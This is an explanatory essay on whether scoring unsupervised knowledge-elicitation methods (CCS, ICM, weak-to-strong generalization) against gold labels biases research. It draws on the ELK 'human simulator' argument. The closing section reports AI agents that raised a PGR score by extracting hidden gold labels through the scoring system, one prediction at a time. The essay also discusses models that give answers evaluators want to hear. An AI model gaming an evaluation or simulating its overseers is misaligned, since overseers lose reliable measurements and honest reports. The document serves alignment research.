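# Whether scoring against gold labels narrowed the search for unsupervised knowledge elicitation

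## What is unsupervised knowledge elicitation, and how do gold labels enter its evaluation?

Unsupervised knowledge elicitation is a group of techniques for getting a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to report what it knows without training it on correct answers. Researchers want these techniques mainly for questions that people cannot answer reliably, but test them mainly on questions that people have already answered, counting how often the model's reports match those answers, called gold labels. It is an open question whether this scoring has favoured techniques that pick up ideas familiar to humans, which are not necessarily the ones that best recover what a model knows.

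*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions one possible use, which is catching AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Suppose a firm gives a language model the records of an automated trading system and the claim "these trades break the law". Nobody at the firm can follow the trades well enough to check. The model outputs "No". Perhaps it found nothing wrong, or perhaps its training rewarded reassuring answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on the blog of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the second possibility as a general risk of training on human approval, because people who cannot judge the work may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. An elicitation method is supposed to recover the model's own verdict, even when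 its output differs. The method's developers can show the firm high scores on school arithmetic and trivia, but they have no score for the trades, because someone would first have to know the answers.

### The basic terms

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses but may not state when asked. A model that learned from web text might output that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, even though its internal states distinguish that claim from true ones. Using the term does not require a theory of machine belief. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information in a model's weights, and they care that something in those weights makes the model predict successfully.

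A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The probe usually takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A good truth probe would return a value near 0 for the activations from "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The hard part is finding the weights. An experimenter who has labels can adjust the weights until the probe's values match the known answers, but an unsupervised method needs some other criterion for choosing them.

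Contrast pairs are one such guide. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, ending once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that what remains is related to truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then looks for a probe that gives the two texts in each pair confident, opposite scores.

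Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to report what it knows on a task without using any correct answers for training. CCS is one example, and another is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. In easy-to-hard generalization, by contrast, experimenters do train on correct answers, but only to easy questions, and hope the result carries over to hard ones.

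A salient feature is a property of the inputs that a model represents so strongly that an unsupervised method tends to pick it up. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a feature salient in a dataset when it corresponds to a direction in activation space and the data vary widely along that direction. Truth can be salient, but so can other features. Farquhar and colleagues added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to a set of film reviews, so that each text contained both the reviewer's opinion and Alice's. A probe that scored the texts by Alice's opinion would be just as confident and consistent as one that scored them by the reviewer's, and the unlabelled data provide no basis for choosing the one the experimenter wanted.

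### Three ways to use a gold label

A gold label is an answer that the experimenter treats as correct and uses to train, select or score a method. Gold-anchored evaluation means judging an elicitation method by how often it agrees with these labels, or by how close its performance comes to that of a model trained on them.

The simplest use of gold labels is to score a method's predictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ICM, defines accuracy as agreement between the model's predictions and a benchmark's "golden" labels. Canavan and colleagues also score methods on a held-out set of questions with known answers, and note that real tasks beyond human ability would have no such set.

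Researchers also use gold labels to build a ceiling, a comparison model that shows how well one could do given the answers. Burns and colleagues fit an ordinary supervised probe to the same activations that CCS reads. Wen and colleagues prompt or fine-tune a model with gold labels, using as many examples as fit into its context, which for one dataset is 160. A raw score is hard to interpret without a ceiling, since 70 per cent is poor if a supervised probe reaches 95 but excellent if it reaches 71. But the comparison also defines success as agreement with the gold labels. If a method recovered something the model knew but the gold labels contradicted, its score would drop further below the ceiling, and readers would take that for a weakness.

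Gold labels are easiest to overlook when they are used to choose settings. CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues try both readings on the test set and report the more accurate one, a step Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it turns a probe that is right 30 per cent of the time into one that is right 70 per cent of the time. (In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how statements joined with "and" could in principle settle the choice without labels.) Experimenters also have to choose which of the model's layers the probe reads. Canavan and colleagues use the layer where CCS does best on an unmodified set of maths problems, which takes labels to find. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled rule for choosing the prompt's wording either, and an experimenter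 who chooses it by test accuracy uses the labels again.

Some choices do not use labels. Burns and colleagues train CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest unsupervised loss, the quantity that training minimises. Wen and colleagues start the main weight in ICM's scoring formula at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow, without consulting validation data. For CCS, a rival method in their comparison, however, they report the best result over all layers and both readings. This favours CCS, so it does not inflate ICM's advantage, but a user without labels could not count on matching that result.

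So a method can be trained without labels and still depend on them for its score, its ceiling and its settings. This dependence matters most when no labels are available. The firm with the trading records would have to pick a layer and a reading without labels to guide it. If it picked the wrong reading of an accurate probe, it would classify every illegal trade as legal. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures of unsupervised elicitation can go unnoticed until one of them does serious damage.

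### Three kinds of gold label

The source of a test's labels also affects what the test can measure. A consensus label records what human judges agreed on. Wen and colleagues use consensus labels for Alpaca, a dataset in which the task is to decide which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. Each test label is the majority vote of four people.

A verified label is based on something independent of the judges' opinion, such as a worked solution or a recorded fact. For a set of school maths problems, Wen and colleagues determine the labels from the final answer and the intermediate steps. Another language model compares these steps with those in the published solution. Marks and Tegmark build their main datasets from statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which can be checked by arithmetic.

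Verified labels in turn differ in whether people would get the question right. For example, *TruthEval* (2024), a collection of 885 statements, calls a statement a "fact" when everyone believes it to be true, and a "misconception" when most people believe it although it is false.

The distinction matters because a method with a high score might be reporting either what the model takes to be true or what a human judge would believe. The literature on latent knowledge calls the first kind of reporter a direct translator and the second a human simulator. A model that learned from human writing could well represent both. Two idealised methods illustrate the difference on yes-no questions to which the model knows the answers. One always reports the truth, and the other always reports the prevailing human belief.

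| Gold label | Example | Score of the method that reports the truth | Score of the method that reports human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus label | Majority vote on the more helpful response | Below 100% if the majority is ever mistaken | 100% |
| Verified label, people get the question right | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" | 100% | 100% |
| Verified label, people get the question wrong | A widespread misconception | 100% | 0% |

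Labels can separate a method that reports the truth from one that reports what people believe only if they are verified and cover questions that people get wrong. On verified labels, the gap between the two methods' scores equals the share of questions that people get wrong. If people err on 30 questions out of 1,000, the method that reports human belief scores 97 per cent, and real methods make enough other mistakes to hide a three-point difference. If people make no errors, the gap is zero, however large the test. Consensus labels can even favour the wrong method, since the method that reports human belief matches them by construction.

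Gold labels separate truth from what people believe only where those people are mistaken. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that they expected some humans to answer falsely, and gave a source for each right answer. They count a claim as false if it holds only within a belief system, such as an astrological claim about the temperament of Libras. Their benchmark therefore helps to distinguish truth from popular misconceptions, but does much less to distinguish it from the beliefs of a careful person. When one participant answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, Lin and colleagues marked 94 per cent of the answers as true. A method that simulated this participant would get the same score on those questions.

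Guessing bloggers' gender from a pair of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, comes closer to what the argument requires. The labels are the genders the bloggers reported. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators, who were right on 60 per cent of the test pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. A method that only reproduced those annotators' answers would score no higher than 60 per cent.

A prompt can also separate truth from belief on questions that most people get right. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instruct models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and test whether a probe's output matches the facts or the character's beliefs. A probe that tracked the opinion of an ordinary well-informed person, rather than the truth, would still pass.

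Researchers often avoid questions that people get wrong, partly because a wrong answer from a method could mean either that the method failed or that the model never knew. Marks and Tegmark restrict their main datasets to statements whose truth value their models very probably know, to keep questions of ability out of the analysis. Von Klinski and colleagues want to test for knowledge that the model demonstrably has, so they discard every question on which the model, as an ordinary assistant, disagrees with the accepted answer. Both decisions are sensible, but they steer the test towards questions on which models and informed humans agree. The underlying difficulty, as Farquhar and colleagues state, is that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Gold labels, which describe the world, are therefore used as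 a substitute for a record of what the model knows.

### The claim in dispute

The suspicion about gold-anchored evaluation has two parts, which need different evidence.

One part of the claim is that scoring against gold labels favours methods for finding human-salient concepts, meaning those that people readily recognise and name, such as sentiment, toxicity or mathematical correctness. Experimenters mostly label such concepts, and a model that learned from human text probably represents many of them strongly. A method that picks up whatever is most salient can therefore score well without being especially good at identifying what the model knows. Canavan and colleagues make a related argument, that the usual test datasets often contain no feature more salient than truth and so could make methods look better than they are.

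Labels on questions that people get wrong only partly ease the worry. The annotators guessed authors' gender badly, but gender is a familiar concept, so a high score there would show that a method can exceed human answers, but not whether it can find anything outside human categories. A gold label also doesn't have to follow a salient concept. Wen and colleagues wrote a task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun, a rule that anyone can label but no model could guess from being asked which poem is better. So if there is a bias, it comes from the concepts that experimenters usually choose to label.

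The other part of the claim is that the reward changed what researchers tried, leading them to develop methods that do well against gold labels and neglect methods that would have done badly there but better on questions like the firm's. This does not follow from the first part. Scoring against gold labels can make a method look better than it is even if researchers would have built it anyway, and they may have used gold labels only because the labels were cheap and made results comparable. Evidence that the reward changed what researchers tried would have to come from the history of the field: the methods they proposed, the reasons they gave, and the ideas they dropped after a poor score.

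## Why does the latent-knowledge argument place the hard case where gold labels fail?

Scoring against gold labels can mislead researchers only if a method can match the labels without recovering what the model knows. The best-known argument that this could happen is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center a year before CCS. It describes two programs that would give the same answers to every question people can check, although only one of them reports what the model knows.

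### The vault and the camera

The argument's example is a vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, but the owner can watch the room through a camera. The system contains a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera would show next. People judge whether the predicted scenes look good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to scenes people would approve of.

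A scene can look good even though the diamond is gone. The search might find a plan, too complicated for anyone to follow, that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every camera.

The predictor, however, has to account for the tampering. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must represent that picture in some way to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. The information is inside the model, but the predicted footage does not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting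 latent knowledge, or ELK, is their name for the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly.

The obvious way to train the reporter is easy-to-hard generalization. A weak AI system operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see what happened and label the scene. The reporter is trained on these labels in the hope that it will also answer correctly about plans that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. But they also describe a way it could fail.

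### Two reporters that fit the same labels

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The two networks may divide up the world differently. For example, a person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

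A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's bag, and answers that the diamond is not on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the predictor's variables for the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers that the diamond is still on the pedestal.

On the easy scenes, the translator and the simulator are both right, since a person watching would also be right. Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers depart from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't steer training toward either one.

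If the people who write the labels make systematic mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the translator loses points for being right. Neither reporter can anticipate random mistakes, such as someone occasionally pressing the wrong key. But if a certain kind of reflection always fools the labellers, a simulator can learn to give the answer they would give.

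In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both parts of this argument. They call a system honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator, whether a person or a program, would consider most probable. Their results concern "robustly capable" systems, which perform optimally however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator unless something in the training method favours an honest system.

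Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a system trained on them could learn to predict either whether code works or whether the engineer would think it works. These predictions differ only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem about learnable mistakes probably overstates what a few bad labels would do in practice, since no real system is always optimal and ordinary training might never learn a rare pattern of errors. Christiano and colleagues also regard bad labels as the more manageable problem. A training method that already favoured the translator could tolerate some errors. If it needed only 10,000 examples, for instance, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong,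 using another AI system to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result. But even perfect labels would only remove the simulator's advantage, leaving it tied with the translator.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects gold-anchored evaluation. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions labelled by human consensus, and 40 of the labels are wrong. The experimenter needs answers to 200 other questions, which have no labels. The model knows these answers too, but people would get 120 of them wrong. Suppose also that neither reporter makes errors of its own.

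| Questions | Scored against | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled questions | Consensus labels, 40 of them wrong | 96% | 100% |
| The same 1,000 questions | Verified labels | 100% | 96% |
| 200 unlabelled questions | The true answers, which the experimenter lacks | 100% | 40% |

An experimenter who chose the reporter with the higher score on consensus labels would choose the simulator, which would be wrong on 120 of the 200 questions that matter. With verified labels, the experimenter would choose the translator. So the argument is most damaging to evaluations that use consensus labels.

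But the translator leads by only four points on the verified labels. If it misread the model on 5 per cent of all questions, it would score 95 per cent and rank below the simulator. The translator would still get 190 of the 200 hard questions right, compared with the simulator's 80. A small test may also contain none of the 40 questions that people got wrong. If the experimenter drew 25 of the 1,000 questions at random, this would happen more than a third of the time.

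Scoring the 40 questions separately would make the difference much clearer, because the imperfect translator would get about 38 right and the simulator none. But the experimenter would need to know which questions people get wrong, and most benchmarks record only the right answers.

The simulator might also imitate someone better informed than the people who took part in the consensus. Suppose it reports what a specialist would conclude after a week's work on each question, and the specialist would get all 1,000 labelled questions right but 60 of the hard ones wrong. The simulator would score 100 per cent on the verified labels, as the perfect translator would, and 70 per cent on the hard questions. Adding more questions of the kind the specialist can answer would not distinguish the simulator from the translator.

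### Why better labels do not settle the matter

Christiano and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they try to improve the labels in their vault example. They first imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the footage, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator's label is correct, so a simulator of the observer answers incorrectly, which gives the translator an advantage.

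The advantage disappears if the reporter simulates a more thorough observer who checks all one hundred weaknesses, because that reporter also matches the operator's labels. It would still fail if the AI system attacked the camera through a transistor effect that no human understands.

One could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics, so that operators could stage these attacks as well. Christiano and colleagues object that people may learn to understand the world more slowly than a network learns to predict it. In that case, explaining everything the predictor had learned would take much more computing power than training it did. With any realistic amount of computing power, the predictor might still use facts that the best-informed people lacked, and a reporter that simulated those people would miss those facts.

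Labels that don't come from human judgment can have a similar problem. Friedl and colleagues note that the evaluator in their theorems need not be human. In the school maths dataset that Wen and colleagues used, for example, another language model compared the steps of each solution with those of a published solution. A reporter that predicted the result of this comparison would match every label, including any wrong ones. Its answers would be true wherever the comparison is accurate, but could be false on problems where the comparison would fail.

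Several reporters can give identical answers on all the available labels, so Christiano and colleagues think training has to consider how a reporter arrives at its answers. One of their ideas is to prefer reporters that read early stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor may compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator could answer early, while a simulator needs the predicted footage. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond later. The predictor could then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it, and a reporter rewarded for answering early might base its answer on that belief. Looking inside a model, as probes do, therefore does not guarantee that a method finds the truth.

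### Does the argument apply to methods that never see labels?

CCS and ICM do not train on gold labels, so training does not directly reward them for copying the labels' mistakes. The argument still applies to them because researchers compare methods by their gold scores. If researchers keep only the methods that score well, this selection has some of the same effect as training in the vault example. It favours methods that match the labels and cannot distinguish between methods that match them equally well.

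Unsupervised methods also need a criterion, and both CCS and ICM look for answers that are consistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues considered a related idea for the vault, which was to compare the reporter's answers about many scenes and penalise it when they are inconsistent. A simulator that treats each scene separately might report tampering where a person could see it but deny it in an almost identical scene where a person could not. But a more sophisticated reporter could make up a consistent account that people would find convincing. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such an account always exists, since otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. They are less sure that a reporter could find it with little computation, and they allow that some consistency check might make answering honestly easier than inventing such an account.

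The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contain a similar objection to rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. The hope was that a translator's answers would vary with facts that people cannot see. A bad reporter could imitate this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would find compatible with the footage.

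A reporter can also fail without simulating anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself when it should be reading the predictor. Such a reporter might score very well on school maths problems by working out the answers itself, but it would fail on harder problems that the predictor could solve and it could not. Gold labels on the easy problems would not reveal this either.

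### Worst case and average case

How worrying this is depends on what one expects of an elicitation method. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, however training shapes the model's internal workings. To find one, they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. They can therefore assume tidy Bayesian networks without believing that real models work that way, because if a method fails in a simple case that could occur, it does not work in every case.

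They give two main reasons for the strict standard. A method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. The strict standard also makes research faster, since they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. They do not claim to know that a solution exists, and Christiano put the chance that one is possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

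On an average-case reading, the question is whether a method usually works on the models developers actually build. On this view, an invented counterexample shows what to test for, and only experiments can show how often the failure occurs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many people who are optimistic about AI safety expect something like this to be enough. These people may believe, for instance, that training on questions people can answer confidently will in practice lead to honest answers on harder ones.

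The same distinction came up in an online discussion of ICM, when a reader asked whether it counted as work on ELK. Another participant replied that it was at least related and that, like CCS, it addressed an average-case version of the problem, in which one wants a model's "true belief" on questions without ground-truth labels. But how excited this participant was about ICM as a practical solution depended on whether it would still work in conditions closer to the most important uses, such as when an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

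In terms of the worked example, the reply was to request more questions on which the translator and the simulator disagree. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later tested several techniques on datasets designed to be more realistic and found that none reliably performed well.

Even someone who only wants a method to work on average has to decide which questions to average over. Questions usually get gold labels because somebody was able to answer them, so a benchmark is likely to contain too few of the questions people get wrong. The human simulator in the worked example answers 96 per cent of the labelled questions correctly, but only 40 per cent of the others. Its benchmark average would be a reliable estimate of its accuracy on unlabelled questions only if people made mistakes at about the same rate on both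 sets.

### Is a method with a high score likely to be a simulator?

A high score on questions people can answer cannot establish that a method works on questions they can't. If a translator and a well-informed simulator would both get that score, observing it gives no reason to favor either one more than before. It does not follow that successful methods are simulators.

In the worked example, a score of 100 per cent on the verified labels would rule out a simulator of the people who got 40 questions wrong, but not a simulator of the specialist. A researcher who later discovered the 40 mistakes in the consensus labels could check whether the method gave the consensus label or the correct answer on each one. That check would be more informative than the overall score, provided the model knew the correct answers.

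When the labels don't distinguish the two reporters, the outcome depends on which one the method finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues give reasons why this might be the translator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator only needs to convert the predictor's variables into human ones. That conversion may be simple for a small predictor but become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The same method could therefore find a translator in an experiment on a small model but a simulator in a larger one. This possibility follows from their assumptions, and they present no measurements of it. Only experiments can show how strongly real models represent human opinion compared with truth.

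Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A method that could find only familiar human concepts might still solve their problem, as long as it found the truth about the diamond, so their argument does not imply that looking for such concepts is a mistake. They fear that the method will instead find what a person would believe about the diamond, which is also a familiar concept. Their argument therefore supports the suspicion that gold labels favour human-salient concepts in one case, where the concept is human belief and the labels do not distinguish it from the truth.

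## What is the case for scoring against gold labels?

A low score against gold labels can show that a method does not work, even though a high score proves little about questions that nobody can answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to a set of school maths problems, the labels are correct, and a method gets half of the problems wrong. The method has failed to recover what the model knows, and its developers have little reason to trust it on problems that nobody can check. Without labels, they might not have noticed the failure.

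### Finding out that a method fails

Gold labels can show that an idea that sounds sensible does not help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase questions and trained it to give the same answer to both versions, since rewording a question does not change the right answer. This did not make the model more accurate on the datasets they tried. Without gold labels, they could have measured only whether the answers had become more consistent.

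Critics of unsupervised elicitation rely on gold labels too. Farquhar and colleagues could show that a probe followed Alice's opinion because they had inserted her opinions and already had labels for the reviewers' opinions. Canavan and colleagues support their criticism of the usual datasets by scoring the methods on other questions with known answers.

Gold labels also let researchers compare methods and check how they work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned from several weaker models and adjusted how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, although it had no information about their accuracy. The experimenters could tell this only because they had gold labels.

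But a low score can also come from a wrong label, or from testing the method on a model that isn't capable enough for it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones.

### Hiding the answers from the supervisor

The firm with the trading records has no labels, but researchers can create a similar situation by withholding labels they do have. Burns and colleagues did this in December 2023, when they replaced the human supervisor with a weak model and tested whether a stronger model could learn from it without copying its mistakes.

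A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on gold labels and then answers new questions, some of them incorrectly. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those answers, without any gold labels. If the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. For comparison, they train another copy of the larger model on gold labels and use its accuracy, the ceiling, as a rough measure of the strong model's full knowledge of the task.

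Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses the result as a single number:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 per cent of the test questions, the student on 81 per cent and the ceiling model on 90 per cent. The student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling were only 63 per cent, a change of one point in the student's accuracy would move its PGR by about 0.33.

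This design partly answers the argument about human simulators. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, because the gold labels are better than the supervisor's. But a student that simulated a better-informed person could still have a high PGR.

The method is not strictly unsupervised, since the weak labels contain some information about the right answers. Burns and colleagues also scored students against gold labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of this, they set aside GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language datasets until the end of the project. They also measured the gain from stopping a student's training when it best matched the gold labels. On the language datasets, this raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training, but they did not count it as a valid method because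 a real user would have no gold labels.

### Results on three kinds of task

The students came from the same family of models as GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin varied widely between tasks. These models are old by current standards, but later researchers have kept the experimental design and the score.

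| Task | Gold label | PGR after simply training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including science, ethics and sentiment | The dataset's own answer | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Encouraging the student to be confident in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but above 0.4 for some small gaps between supervisor and student | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
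| Choosing between chatbot responses | The response a human labeller preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training on the conversations without the preferences |

The largest improvement on the language datasets came from Burns and colleagues' auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually gets three quarters of the weight. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 but the student's answer is "no", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, and training pushes the student towards "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

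Even a PGR of 0.8 can leave a lot of ability unused. In its summary of the research, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor.

Of the three tasks, the chatbot task most closely resembles how developers train AI assistants, and it had the lowest scores. Its labels are also the hardest to interpret, because they record preferences rather than facts.

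### Would people's mistakes be easier to imitate?

Burns and colleagues name imitation saliency as one of two main differences between their experiments and people supervising a more capable system. A future model that has learned from human text may represent human judgments, including mistaken ones, so strongly that training it on human labels produces a human simulator. GPT-4 had no comparable reason to represent the judgments of a small language model. In the experiments, larger student models agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded agreement.

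Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer, which the student could simply copy, and asked for the student's own. Compared with the original tasks, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

A less extreme test than writing the answer into the question gave a similar result. Both supervisor and student were probes on the same model's activations. The supervisor used only some of the activation values available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, and it did not become much more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead made the same proportion of labels wrong at random, the student became substantially more accurate than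 its labels, because it could not predict the random errors and, with enough data, they largely cancelled out.

Later research has mostly tried to stop students from learning their supervisors' mistakes. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) contains a theoretical analysis in which the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes improving both the weak labels and the questions, and reports a PGR of up to 1 for some models on mathematics. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which questions the strong model can answer, then trains the model on its own answers to them. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions and generalized, to some degree, to other subjects and difficulty levels.

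These methods address the mistakes of weak models, but human mistakes may be harder to avoid. When Wen and colleagues prompted a model with their annotators' guesses about bloggers' gender, the model did not show its full ability.

Imitation saliency therefore means that we can't infer a high PGR under human supervision from a high PGR under a small model's supervision. It is a weaker objection to hiding gold labels, because Burns and colleagues detected the problem from low scores in the copying test. They suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model, so that the supervisor's mistakes would be human and experimenters would still have better labels for scoring. This test would be more realistic, though adults supervising a system more capable than themselves might make different mistakes from children.

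### Were the answers in the training text?

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The human writing GPT-4 was trained on very probably included simple science questions like the ones in the test. Recovering an answer that people have written down many times may be easier than recovering something a model worked out for itself, and people may not have written any such answers about the firm's trades.

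The scores fit this worry, since they were highest on the language datasets, where leakage seems most likely. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and Burns and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the gap between the language datasets and the chatbot task.

They also ran an experiment with images that avoids this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right on 56.6 per cent of the test images. The students were probes on two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. One student reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of 0.578. The other, which used a more capable model, reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of 0.415.

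So a student can outperform its supervisor even if nobody has told the underlying model the names of the categories. But people had chosen those categories and could recognise them in a photograph. The experiment is good evidence that elicitation does not depend on the model having seen the answers, but we can learn little from it about knowledge that people have no concepts for.

The theoretical paper *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak labels as a way of bringing out a feature that the strong model had already learned. In its mathematical model, the strong model becomes more accurate if the text it would generate is more concentrated on the relevant task. This could explain why training on task-related text first helps, even without labels. It also suggests that knowledge could be hard to elicit simply because its subject was rare in the training data.

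Leakage weakens the analogy but does not invalidate it. Scores on familiar questions probably overestimate how well a method would do on unfamiliar ones, though the image experiment gives some reason to expect that it would still work to some extent. Researchers can also choose questions that a model could not have memorised, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they did for the tests they gave to AI agents.

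Burns and colleagues openly assume that future models will have a natural concept of something like honesty, which people would endorse if they understood everything the model did. A high score can carry over to harder questions only if that concept is also distinct enough from human opinion that a method won't confuse the two.

### AI agents that tried to raise the score

A numerical score also lets researchers automate the search for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise PGR. The copies worked separately but shared findings and code. Each could propose a method, train models with it, submit predictions for the test questions and receive a PGR. The experimenters removed the gold labels from the copies' workspaces.

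The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The weak supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student about 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' methods made real use of the strong model's knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, ran CCS on the student's activations and gave more weight to training examples where the CCS probe agreed with the supervisor. The agent decided which of the probe's two groups meant "yes" by choosing the reading that agreed with most of the weak labels. The original CCS paper had used gold labels for this step.

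Other methods raised the score without eliciting anything. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted hidden gold labels through the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks before running the agents.

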